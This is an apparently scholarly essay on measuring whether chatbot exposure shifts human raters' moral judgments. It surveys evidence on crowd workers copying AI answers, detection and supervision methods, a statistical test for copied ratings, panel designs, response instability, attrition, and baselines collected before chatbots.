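Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) moved the task to Prolific in a larger follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*. They estimated in July 2023 that about 30% of summaries there came from a language model, then randomly assigned 720 workers to different countermeasures. The estimate was 27.6% with no countermeasure and 15.9% when the researchers asked workers not to use language models and displayed the abstract as an image, which is harder to copy. Asking workers afterward was unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 who left near-conclusive evidence, such as pasted fragments of ChatGPT's interface, admitted using it.

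The researchers chose summarizing because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot. In moral rating, by contrast, clicking "acceptable" takes seconds, and consulting a chatbot first would slow the rater down. The 30% figure is therefore a reasonable guide to tasks where raters write long justifications, but probably far too high for tasks where they only click.

Two later surveys report similar numbers, but neither measures the share of answers written with language models. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) reports that 34% of the Prolific users surveyed had used language models to help with open-ended questions. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) puts that survey's sample at around 800 and reports that fewer than 10% used the models very frequently. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*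 (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed language-model use. That count doesn't distinguish researchers who noticed one case from those who found hundreds, and researchers who had run into the problem were probably more willing to take the survey.

By mid-2025, researchers who logged typing and pasting on Prolific were finding less AI use. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher, Gold and colleagues, 2026) found that about 9% of 928 participants had submitted text they could not have typed themselves, which suggests AI or some other outside help. In a short survey about drones, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) flagged 8% of participants on Prolific but 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Sampling error cannot explain a gap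 that wide, even with only about 50 people in each group.

The best evidence comes from workers' ChatGPT histories. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) obtained the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly. They matched the two by time and had a language model judge whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of the 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, with no detectable rise over the period, although 68% of the workers had used it for at least one submission.

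Applying each figure to the example shows how much depends on the choice of estimate:

| Estimate | What the researchers counted | Share | Measured approval if the same share of ratings came from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues, Mechanical Turk, 2023 | Summaries | 33–46% | 63–68% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues, Prolific, 2023 | Summaries | about 30% | 62% |
| Xu and Malkin, Mechanical Turk, 2025 | Participants | 83.7% | 83.5% |
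| Xu and Malkin, Prolific, 2025 | Participants | 8% | 53.2% |
| Asher and colleagues, Prolific, 2025 | Participants | about 9% | 53.6% |
| Sehgal and colleagues, Prolific, 2022–2026 | Submissions | 1% | 50.4% |

If 1% of raters copied their answers from a chatbot, the average approval rate could rise by at most one percentage point, even if the chatbot always approved and those raters never would have. Copying on that scale could not explain an eight-point shift.

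The true share on Prolific could be somewhat higher, because most of the 408 workers also used other chatbots, whose histories the researchers did not collect. People who cheat a lot may also have been reluctant to hand over their records, although those who declined the second request used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed. The share could instead be somewhat lower, because all 408 were regular ChatGPT users and many Prolific workers are not. A submission counted if ChatGPT helped with even one question, so the share of individual answers is smaller than 1%.

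### Clicked answers and contractors

Sehgal and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence on ratings. About half of the assisted submissions, or only about one in 200 of all submissions, included help with a choice, a rating or another answer from a fixed range. About half of the assisted submissions included help with something subjective or personal, such as an attitude or an evaluation.

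Averages across a platform can hide a few heavy users. The top 5% of workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, and excluding them reduced the overall rate from 1% to 0.4%. Heavy users matter more to a developer than to a researcher running a one-off survey, because a professional rater may judge thousands of items. If three raters in a pool of ten copied everything, and all ten judged the same number of items, 30% of the pool's judgments would be copied even if copying were rare in the industry.

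Contractors may also have stronger reasons to use AI than survey takers do. In the Prolific records, AI assistance was more common on longer and better-paid tasks, and some training work is both. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several of OpenAI's contractors lost their jobs for using AI. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026), the agencies involved manage more than 10,000 contractors and audit them for AI-assisted shortcuts. Futurism, citing documents obtained by the magazine *Inc.*, reports an earlier case at the data-labeling company Scale AI, where contributors to a program for training Google's models submitted large amounts of poor work between March 2023 and April 2024, some of it generated by GPT models.

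These accounts show that professional raters submit AI-written work, but none gives the share of ratings affected. Counting dismissals would not reveal that share, because agencies also dismiss more raters when they audit more.

Some submissions may involve no person. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, tested 5,200 respondents for AI agents, programs that can complete a survey by themselves. They detected agents in 11–16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* notes that Prolific funded the study and built the detector. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports much higher figures, with 6% to 41% of participants failing its AI tests, depending on the platform, compared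 with 2.4% of people tested in person. The two studies used different tests, and a person who relies heavily on a chatbot might fail one and pass the other.

### What logs can detect

Most detection methods look for signs of AI use in text, and a rating contains no text. Xu and Malkin flagged anyone who admitted using AI, who pasted an answer to every open-ended question, or who both copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere. A rater who asks an AI for a verdict on a scenario can enter her rating without pasting anything. A log would record it if she copied the scenario, but she can photograph the screen with her phone instead.

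The remaining signals are weak. Participants whom Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI clicked about as often as the others. They switched browser tabs more, but a rule that flagged frequent switching matched the researchers' main test only slightly better than a rule that flagged nobody would have. The first agreed with the main test 79.9% of the time, and the second would have agreed about 77% of the time, because the main test flagged 46 of 199 participants. Completion speed may even be misleading. Nearly two-thirds of the researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed AI use cited unusually fast completion as a sign, but Xu and Malkin's suspected users had a longer median time than everyone else, though that difference could be due to chance.

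It is also unclear how people who paste chatbot text answer questions that only require a click. Xu and Malkin included a multiple-choice comprehension question that leading chatbots answered correctly. Only 67% of the suspected AI users got it right, compared with 91% of the others. Many of the suspected users had probably asked a chatbot for the text and clicked carelessly through the rest. Careless clicking also distorts a pool's average, but it pulls the average on a yes-or-no question toward 50%, whereas copying pulls it toward the chatbot's answer.

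Platforms' own safeguards leave the same gap. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, says that its checks for autonomous agents have covered every question in a study since February 2026, but its checks for AI-generated answers cover only free text. The risk of losing payment is not much of a deterrent either. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 AI-assisted submissions that had reached a payment decision in studies whose instructions clearly prohibited AI, and researchers had approved all of them.

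### Supervised sessions

Watching raters work is a more reliable check. The developer would randomly select some raters to judge scenarios without access to a chatbot, either in a room or on a monitored computer. This would stop them from copying chatbot answers, but any change in their own views would still affect their judgments. Supervision therefore separates chatbot-written answers from AI-induced changes in raters' views, which logs cannot do.

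In the example, unsupervised raters would approve 62% of the time and supervised ones 50%. The developer could also put the scenario to the chatbot repeatedly and learn that it approves 90% of the time. Rearranging the earlier formula then gives the share of copied answers:

s = (62 − 50) ÷ (90 − 50) = 30%.

Raters may judge more strictly, or more carefully, when someone is watching. To check, the developer could include scenarios on which the chatbot approves about as often as supervised raters do. Copying the chatbot's answers would barely change the average on those scenarios, so any gap between the supervised and unsupervised groups would have to come from supervision.

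Supervising everyone would be expensive. Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, compared online participants with AI agents and with people in a laboratory, and found high-quality data on some platforms but not others. They suggest recruiting widely for a first study and inviting back only the participants who give high-quality answers. This is a problem for moral ratings because careful people may hold different moral views from careless ones, and the screening would change the pool that the developer wants to compare with an earlier one.

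### A statistical test for copied ratings

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, offer a method that needs only the ratings and some labels from a chatbot. It relies on the idea that people who consider a question themselves will share some reactions that the chatbot lacks. For yes-or-no judgments, it works roughly as follows:

1. The developer has a chatbot judge the same scenarios, or a sample of them.
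2. It sorts the scenarios by the chatbot's verdict, so that those the chatbot approved are in one group and those it rejected are in another.
3. Within each group, it measures how often a rater agrees with a randomly chosen colleague about the same scenario.
4. It subtracts how often the rater's verdict on one scenario matches the colleague's verdict on a different scenario from the same group. This removes agreement that arises only because both approve of most things.
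5. It averages the results over the groups, weighted by how common each chatbot verdict is.

Suppose that, among the scenarios the chatbot approved, two honest raters each approve 60% and agree about the same scenario 70% of the time. Their verdicts on two different scenarios would match 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, so each rater scores 0.70 − 0.52 = 0.18. A rater who copies the chatbot approves every scenario in this group, so she matches an honest rater 60% of the time whether or not they are judging the same scenario, and scores zero. A rater who clicks at random also scores zero on average.

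The guarantee covers every cheating strategy only if the developer's chatbot labels account for nearly everything that copied answers share with one another and with the right answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this condition with five language models and found that it generally fails, because two runs of the same model resemble each other in ways that a third run does not capture.

A weaker condition is enough if cheaters answer some questions honestly and copy or guess the rest. After the developer accounts for its own chatbot's labels, honest answers must have more in common with each other than copied answers have with honest ones or with other copied ones. This generally held when the developer used the same model as the cheaters, but the developer may not know which model they used. The condition does not cover a rater who forms her own view and then lets the chatbot settle her doubts.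 Zhang and colleagues consider such mixed strategies unrealistic for people trying to save effort, but a conscientious rater might well work this way.

The method was tested by replacing some of the people in real datasets with simulated cheaters. One dataset contained 10,461 comparisons between two chatbot answers, much like the ratings used in RLHF. On average, a real rater outscored a simulated cheater about 85% of the time, compared with 70% for the best older methods. For ratings of hateful comments, the new method barely beat the best older one, 85% to 84%. Even at 85%, many honest raters score below some cheaters, so the method is more useful for warning a developer about a pool of raters than for deciding whom to dismiss.

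Newer models may also make honest raters harder to distinguish. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that agreement between language models and human annotators closely tracked agreement among the humans, on easy and hard tasks alike. This suggests that people may share less once the model's labels are taken into account, but it does not refute the weaker condition, which concerns what they still share.

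For moral judgments, the method cannot distinguish a rater who has sincerely adopted the chatbot's outlook from one who copies its answers, because both give the same answers and get the same score. A rater with unusual moral views may also score low because she rarely agrees with her colleagues, and removing such raters would shift the pool toward the majority view.

### Who the raters are

A rater pool may not resemble the public even if every answer is a person's own. In late 2024, researchers asked the same questions about AI of 1,099 US adults from nationally representative panels and 1,510 recruited through Prolific's representative-sample option. The Prolific group matched the census on age and sex, but 51% had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 39% of the panel group. The Prolific group was also more liberal and less religious, and 64% had had a conversation with an AI or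 robot, compared with 29% of the panel group.

Prolific users also expressed less moral concern for AI than the panel group, and 57% of them supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66% of the panel group. The gap in moral concern remained after the researchers adjusted for demographics. Differences in demographics and experience with AI together accounted for only about 4% of it, so reweighting the Prolific sample on those traits would barely have narrowed it. Prolific users' greater exposure to AI does not explain the gap either, because people with more exposure tended to express more moral concern for AI.

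These questions were about AI, so they do not show how Prolific users differ from the public on promises or honesty. A stable difference would not by itself create a shift over time, but changing the source of raters would. For example, a developer that moved from the panels to Prolific would record a nine-point fall in support for the ban even if nobody had changed their mind.

### Turnover and new instructions

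Ordinary turnover has the same effect more gradually. It can also change the amount of copying, since the survey of Prolific users found that newer users were more likely to report using AI. Audits, by contrast, reduce copying. If an agency dismissed everyone who copied from a chatbot, measured approval in the original example could drop from 62% to 50% in a month, and the developer might mistake this for a change in moral opinion.

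Some of this turnover is involuntary. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists loss of access to work among their working conditions. To estimate the effect of turnover on moral ratings, a developer needs to know who left and how they had judged. If it keeps each rater's answers under a stable identifier, it has this information and can calculate separately how much of a shift came from raters who stayed.

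New rating guidelines that lower the bar for "acceptable" can change every rater's answers on the same day. If the developer issues the guidelines alongside a new model, the jump will coincide with a change in AI exposure.

A developer can measure this effect with little extra work if it plans ahead. When it introduces new guidelines, it can randomly assign half the raters to keep using the old ones for a week while both groups rate the same scenarios. If approval is 51% under the old guidelines and 54% under the new ones, the change in instructions accounts for a three-point rise in any later comparison across that date. Once every rater has switched, the developer can still ask some of them to apply the old guidelines again, but they may find it hard to forget the new ones.

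## Asking the same raters again over time

A developer that keeps each rater's answers under a stable identifier can ask the same people the same questions again. Social scientists call such a group a panel. Comparing a panel's earlier and later answers removes composition change, because both averages come from the same people, and shows which raters changed their answers.

Suppose 1,000 raters judge the man who cancels on his friend, and approval rises from 50% to 53% in a year. If the developer drew a new sample each year, it would see only those two averages. With a panel, it might find that 30 raters switched to approval and nobody switched away, in which case something probably persuaded a small group. Or it might find that 80 switched to approval and 50 switched away, in which case many raters are giving inconsistent answers and any real shift is small by comparison.

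Even when the same raters answer each round, their answers can shift for reasons other than a change in moral judgment. New instructions change what an answer means, and a rater who has started copying from a chatbot since the last round looks the same in the data as one who has changed her mind. The developer also has to allow for how often people contradict themselves when their views haven't changed.

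### Changed answers within days

The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues measured this over about a week, using members of the public instead of professional raters. Participants did up to five sessions, about 45 hours apart on average. In each session, they saw 60 pairs of hypothetical patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight facts, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children and any past violent crimes.

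Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. In two of them, seven of the eight facts favored the same patient. In the other four, as many facts favored one patient as the other. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and the positions of the patients to make the repeated pairs harder to recognize. For each participant and each repeated pair, they calculated:

response stability = times the participant chose their usual patient ÷ times they saw the pair

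The "usual" patient is the one the rater chose at least half the time, so stability lies between 0.5 and 1. Someone who saw a pair ten times and chose the same patient eight times has a stability of 0.8, or an instability of 20%.

Instability averaged 6–20% depending on the pair and was lowest for the two lopsided pairs. Participants were also less stable when their other choices suggested a pair was a close call for them, and when they took more facts into account. The study did not expose anyone to AI, and people have little time to rethink their morals in a week, so most of these reversals are probably noise.

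Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) found much the same in two smaller, earlier kidney studies, reported in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. Each ran up to ten sessions over two weeks, and the analysis covered 19 participants in one and 52 in the other. When nearly everyone agreed on a pair, participants departed from their usual answer at most 1% of the time. On the four pairs that divided participants most, the paper's tables show instability of 10–14%, though its abstract gives 10–18%.

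Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause. In the larger of the two studies, participants took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. On one pair, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. Participants wavered most when they found the two patients almost equally deserving. This is inconvenient for a developer, who has no answer key for contested moral questions and most needs to detect drift on them.

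People who rate AI outputs may be even less consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people recruited through Prolific judged which of two chatbot answers to their own past questions was better, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is tiny, and the questions were not specifically moral.

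Ghafouri and colleagues found similar inconsistency in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. They identified 683 cases in which one rater scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One rater scored the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100. In a second dataset, about harm, raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a developer probably could not avoid the problem by recruiting different people. The paper notes that more widely used preference datasets rarely include repeated judgments by the same rater, so developers cannot use them to measure instability.

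### Changes in how people decide

Someone can give inconsistent answers while applying the same principles throughout. To look for changes in the principles, Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each participant's 60 choices in each session. The model estimates how much weight the person gave to each fact, and it can predict their choice for any pair of patients. The researchers used the models from two sessions to predict choices for the same 10,000 random pairs, then calculated:

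model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the two models agree on 85% of the pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.35/0.5, or 0.7. A value of 1 means the models always agree, and 0 means they agree only as often as they would by chance.

Model stability fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). Some of this drift may come from participants learning the task, because each participant's longest gap starts with the first session, when the task was new.

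Fitted models also exaggerate how much people change, because 60 choices are too few to estimate the weights exactly. Boerstler and colleagues estimated this error by simulating participants who each followed a fixed rule. Models fitted to different sessions of the same simulated participant agreed on about 88% of pairs, compared with about 80% for real participants. More than half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions could therefore be fitting error. Even so, models of the same person in different sessions agreed only about six percentage points more often than models of two different people.

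Keswani and colleagues divided their participants at the median on both kinds of stability. The 196 people with more stable answers tended to simplify, relying more and more over the sessions on the fact they considered most important. Another 55 had unstable answers but stable models. They kept weighing many facts in much the same way, which probably left them with many close calls. The remaining 153 had unstable answers and models whose weights kept changing. They also answered faster than the group of 55, so some may have been choosing almost at random.

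If a participant's choices simplify over time until she decides almost entirely by years of life gained, she may be tired and looking for a shortcut, or she may have worked out what matters most to her. Her choices would look the same either way, but a developer would want to discount her later answers if she was tired and prefer them if she had worked out what matters to her.

### How many raters a panel needs

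Response instability limits how small a shift a panel can detect. Suppose 13% of raters, the middle of the range in the kidney study, answer an item differently on re-asking although nothing has changed. Even if switches in either direction are equally likely, the numbers will rarely match exactly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a net shift at the 5% significance level, a developer needs approximately:

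raters = 7.85 × share who switch ÷ (net shift)²

Detecting a three-point shift requires 7.85 × 0.13/0.03², or about 1,130 raters. Two separate samples of people giving one answer each would need about 4,400 people apiece. A panel of 1,130 is still large for these studies. Keswani and colleagues' main analysis had 404 raters, which makes the smallest detectable shift about five points. With the 132 who completed all five sessions, it is about nine points.

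The assumption of 13% is also optimistic. The kidney study measured instability as the share of answers that depart from a person's usual one, but the formula uses the share of people whose two answers differ. These shares are equal only if some raters answer at random and the rest always give the same answer. If every rater departed from their usual answer 13% of the time, two answers would differ about 23% of the time, because either could be the unusual one. The developer would then need nearly 2,000 raters. At the 32% found in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, it would need about 2,800.

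Asking about many items helps, because reversals on different items partly cancel. If they were independent, averaging over 20 items would cut the required number of raters by a factor of 20, from 1,130 to about 57. They are unlikely to be fully independent, since a rater in a forgiving mood may become more lenient on several items at once. Even a correlation of 0.05 between a rater's changes on any two items has a noticeable effect:

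| Raters | Smallest detectable shift, one item | Average of 20 items, independent changes | Average of 20 items, correlation of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,130 | 3 points | 0.7 points | 0.9 points |
| 404 | 5 points | 1.1 points | 1.6 points |
| 132 | 9 points | 2.0 points | 2.7 points |

Averaging across items works best when judgments on all of them are expected to shift in the same direction. If raters became more forgiving of broken promises and stricter about lying, an average over both could stay the same. A developer could instead ask about each item several times per round, which reduces noise without mixing topics, but raters may then remember their earlier answers.

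### Raters who leave

A panel rules out changes in who is answering only among the people who stay in it. Of the 1,410 people who took part in the kidney study, 1,227 passed the attention checks. Only 404 had at least three usable sessions, and 132 completed all five. The study lasted little more than a week, so a developer following raters for years could expect heavy losses too. Boerstler and colleagues had the same problem on a smaller scale. In their first study, 57% of recruits answered every question, and in their second, 35% did.

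Losing raters at random would only make the estimates less precise. Selective drop-out, in which those who leave would have changed differently from those who stay, is a greater danger. Suppose 60% of a panel leaves, and approval then rises by eight points among those who left and by two points among those who stayed. The true rise for the original pool is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6 points, but the panel shows a rise of only two because those who left are no longer surveyed. This could easily happen with AI exposure. Raters who rely heavily on chatbots may lose their jobs in an audit, and those who dislike reading AI text all day may look for other work.

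Comparing the first-round answers of raters who left with those of raters who stayed is a useful check. If those who left were already more lenient, the developer can give more weight to the lenient raters who stayed. But two people who start with the same views can still change differently, and reweighting by first-round answers won't reveal this. The only sure remedy is to find the raters who left and ask them again. Paying them for an occasional short session would probably cost much less than replacing the whole panel.

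If the developer knows nothing about the raters who left, it can infer little about the original pool from those who stayed. If 404 of 1,410 raters remain and 53% of them approve, approval in the original pool could be anywhere from 15% to 87%, depending on what the other 1,006 think. Without questioning those 1,006, the developer can narrow that range only by making an assumption about them.

### Practice, fatigue and memory

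Being in a panel can change a person's answers. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) studied 25 people, including psychologists and teenagers, who labeled techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-generated dialogues. Each person labeled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch.

The total number of technique labels hardly changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, but on average across the techniques, annotators kept only 65% of the individual labels. They worked faster the second time and felt more confident, though they found the work more demanding. The researchers interpret many of the changes as growing skill, partly because language models trained on the later labels performed slightly better.

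This is some of the most direct evidence that rating work changes raters' judgments, but it cannot show how much of the change came from AI. Over the same period, the annotators practiced the task, attended a session to clarify it and read more than 200 AI-generated dialogues. A panel of raters who judge chatbot outputs professionally would have the same problem. Practice might make them notice more harms and so become stricter, whether a person or a chatbot had written the text.

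Fatigue could have a different effect, because a tired participant might pay attention to fewer facts. A session in the kidney study took about 22 minutes. A developer can test for fatigue by randomizing whether a repeated item comes early or late. If raters are more lenient toward the same item when it comes late, fatigue is affecting their answers, and the developer should compare only answers given at similar points in a session.

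Remembering earlier answers tends to hide changes in raters' judgments. A rater who recalls approving of something last month may approve again to appear consistent, even if she now has doubts. Shuffling the details, as both kidney studies did, makes recall harder but not impossible, so responses may be less stable than those studies found. Longer gaps between rounds reduce the problem but leave more time for judgments to change for reasons other than AI exposure.

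A developer can measure the combined effect of earlier questioning by randomly holding back part of the pool from the first round. Suppose that in the second round, raters who have seen the scenarios before approve 56% of the time and those seeing them for the first time approve 54%. Earlier questioning then raised approval by about two percentage points, provided similar raters dropped out of each group.

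### Lasting change and temporary fluctuation

Two rounds of ratings cannot show whether a change will last. A rater who disapproved in January and approved in July may have changed her mind, or one of the two answers may not have reflected her usual view. With a third round, researchers can distinguish these explanations across a panel, though not for any one person.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compare two simple models of how people answer:

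- Settled views: current answer = fixed personal tendency + temporary influence
- Lasting updates: current answer = previous answer + new influence

If views are settled, the first and second answers are equally good guides to the third, because each is the same tendency plus some noise. If people make lasting updates, the second answer is a better guide, because it includes any change since the first. Kiley and Vaisey estimate the balance between the two with this equation:

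expected third answer = constant + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third, and φ is the share of the weight on the second answer. A φ of 0.5 indicates settled views, and values closer to 1 indicate more lasting change.

The researchers applied this test to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults. The panels answered three times, about two years apart, between 2006 and 2014, before modern chatbots existed. For 75 of the questions, the researchers found no evidence of lasting change. For most of the others, people's second answers predicted their third only slightly better than their first answers did.

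One question was whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered all three times, 257 gave different answers in the first two rounds, and 147 of those kept the new answer in the third. If everyone had settled views, about 129 of the 257 would have kept it by chance, since the third answer would be equally likely to match either of the first two. Kiley and Vaisey treat the excess of about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change.

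That probably understates the number. If people who really changed their minds all kept the new answer, and half of the others did so by chance, then:

lasting changes = 2 × number who kept the new answer − number who first switched

This gives 2 × 147 − 257, or 37 people, which is still less than 2% of the sample. A developer could use the same calculation. If 130 of 1,000 raters switched between the first two rounds and 80 of them kept the new answer in the third, about 30 had probably changed their minds for good, give or take 20 or so.

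In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) used a different statistical method on the same questions, treating each panel separately. Of the 536 resulting datasets, 71% fit settled views better, 16% fit lasting updates better, and the rest were inconclusive.

Other researchers dispute how far this conclusion extends. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) notes that panels lasting only a few years find stability, while growing evidence from longer panels shows change after major life events. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* measures how much people change rather than whether they change. Across 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries, it finds that change within individuals is common but generally small.

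Lasting change can also be more common when public debate moves quickly. Answers to all six General Social Survey questions about gay rights showed signs of it, during years when prominent politicians announced support for same-sex marriage. Low rates of lasting change on most questions before chatbots therefore do not mean that raters would resist a new and widespread influence.

The three-round test can miss AI influence that shifts all raters equally. If chatbots raised every rater's score on a 100-point scale by five points, the constant in the equation would account for the rise, and φ would not change. Vaisey and Kiley's later method allows the average to move between rounds, but would classify this pattern as settled views with a new average. A developer should therefore check the change in the average as well as φ.

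The test also can't distinguish a repeated influence from a lasting one. Suppose a chatbot makes a rater more lenient for an hour, and she consults it before every session. Her second and third answers will both be more lenient, as if she had permanently changed her mind. Asking her again after a few weeks without chatbots would help distinguish the two cases.

### Why raters changed

Even a large panel with little drop-out would not show what caused a shift. Suppose 3% of raters came to approve of the man who cancels and still approved a year later. One rater may have adopted a chatbot's view and another may have watched a friend burn out, but their answers would follow the same pattern.

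Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot explain why people's preferences change, and recommend also asking for their reasons. Those reasons might help distinguish changes caused by reflection from changes caused by fatigue, but experiments suggest that people are poor judges of whether AI has influenced them. A comparison group with less exposure to AI would be more informative. The developer would also need answers from before the exposure began, but most people on a panel that started today would already have used chatbots for years.

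## Comparing new judgments with datasets collected before chatbots

Older datasets can supply the early answers that a new panel lacks. A developer can take moral questions that people answered before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, ask today's raters the same questions with the wording unchanged, and compare the answers. The earlier respondents had almost no exposure to AI-written text. But they are usually different people from today's raters, so the difference between the two averages can include every component of an observed shift, from AI-induced change to noise.

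### The main baselines

There are five main candidates for comparison. The Moral Machine was a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* reports that it went viral. The Moral Foundations Vignettes are one-sentence descriptions of someone misbehaving, such as a boy setting traps to kill stray cats.

AI researchers built the other three datasets. For *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) paid workers to write and label rules of everyday conduct, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". For *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) collected votes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and paid workers to compare pairs of actions. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of scenarios with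 moral verdicts.

| Dataset | Date | Who answered | What they judged | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Foundations Vignettes | Published 2015 | Online panel members aged 18–40 | How wrong an act is, from 0 to 4 | 132 vignettes, at first with about 30 ratings each |
| Moral Machine | Published 2018 | Visitors to the website | Which of two groups a car should spare | 1.3 million people, up to 13 dilemmas each |
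| Scruples (stories) | November 2018 to April 2019 | Reddit users | Who was in the wrong | 32,766 stories, 626,714 votes |
| Scruples (pairs) | Published 2020 | Mechanical Turk workers | Which of two actions is less ethical | 10,000 pairs, 5 or 10 votes each |
| Social Chemistry 101 | Published 2020 | 137 Mechanical Turk workers | Features of a rule, such as how many people would agree with it | 292,000 rules, 400 of them rated by 50 workers each |
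| ETHICS | Published 2020 | Mechanical Turk workers, plus Reddit votes | Whether an act is clearly wrong, and related questions | Over 130,000 examples |

The Moral Machine dataset is large but incomplete. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, which gives the figure of 1.3 million, could use only the 51,122 people who had answered all 13 dilemmas. The questions are also narrow. They measure nine preferences, such as sparing the young over the elderly, and none concerns honesty or promises (*Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, 2025).

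Social Chemistry 101 has the advantages of paid raters and rules about ordinary life, but the raters did not record their own verdicts. For the label that runs from "very bad" to "very good", Forbes and colleagues told them to transcribe the judgment already in the rule. Given a rule against running a blender at 5am, a rater who saw nothing wrong with it was still supposed to mark it as bad, and could express disagreement only by estimating that few people would agree with the rule. Asking these questions again would mostly show whether raters' beliefs about public opinion had changed.

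ETHICS has a different problem because Hendrycks and colleagues removed most of the disagreement. They discarded scenarios on which workers disagreed, avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing, and kept long Reddit stories only if at least 95% of voters agreed. Raters in India matched 93.9% of the labels on one of the tests. If raters on another continent answer so few questions differently, a modest AI-induced change would be hard to detect. The researchers also released about 1,000 stories on which Reddit users had split, and these would be a better choice.

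Social Chemistry 101 offers a similar choice between contested and consensus norms. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) separates the dataset's contested norms, which workers thought about half of people or fewer would endorse, from its consensus norms. Ratings of contested norms have room to move in either direction.

Choosing items by their old results can create an apparent shift through regression to the mean, which also complicated the Hong Kong chatbot experiment. In one Scruples pair, all five workers judged that telling a mother and grandmother to keep a toddler quiet in the library was less ethical than putting parsley on a roommate's eggs. If only 80% of all workers held that view, five randomly chosen workers would still all hold it about a third of the time. A developer that selected unanimous pairs and asked 1,000 new raters would then see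 agreement on this pair fall from 100% to about 80%, even though nobody had changed their mind. Using every item or a random sample avoids this.

### Raters who were already reading chatbots

In 2022, before ChatGPT, Anthropic released a dataset in which crowd workers compared pairs of replies from its language models for helpfulness and harmlessness. Early preference datasets like this one closely resemble what raters do now, more so than dilemmas about self-driving cars do. But the crowd workers spent hours reading model outputs, so they were already exposed to AI in the way that matters most for raters.

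*The Moral Integrity Corpus* (2022) describes another such group. Its 186 Mechanical Turk workers read chatbots' replies and wrote the moral rule each reply suggested to them. They could also search the rules in Social Chemistry 101 for examples, so they had access to another dataset's moral verdicts as they worked.

These raters had already been exposed to AI, so comparing new judgments with theirs estimates only the change since 2022. If reading replies at work had raised their approval of some act by two points, the baseline would already include that rise, and the comparison would miss it. Standards for chatbots have probably changed too. A rater who has used much better models may rate a reply lower than she would have in early 2022, even if her moral views haven't changed.

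### Whether anyone has asked again

A search of arXiv and PubMed found no study that has asked new people questions from these datasets since 2023 and compared their answers with the old ones, though one may have appeared elsewhere. A few projects have done something similar.

*Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles* used the Moral Machine's original images and kept its wording as close as possible to the original. But after each answer, participants saw what the researchers presented as an AI's decision on the same dilemma, which sometimes contradicted their own, so the experiment itself exposed them to AI influence before their later answers. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) draws on 684,360 comments from the forum behind Scruples, but the comments concern different stories from those in Scruples, and a change in verdicts could simply mean that people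 now post about different conflicts. Researchers have also adapted the Moral Foundations Vignettes for Dutch and Brazilian respondents, but any difference from the original ratings could come from the country or the translation as easily as from the passage of time.

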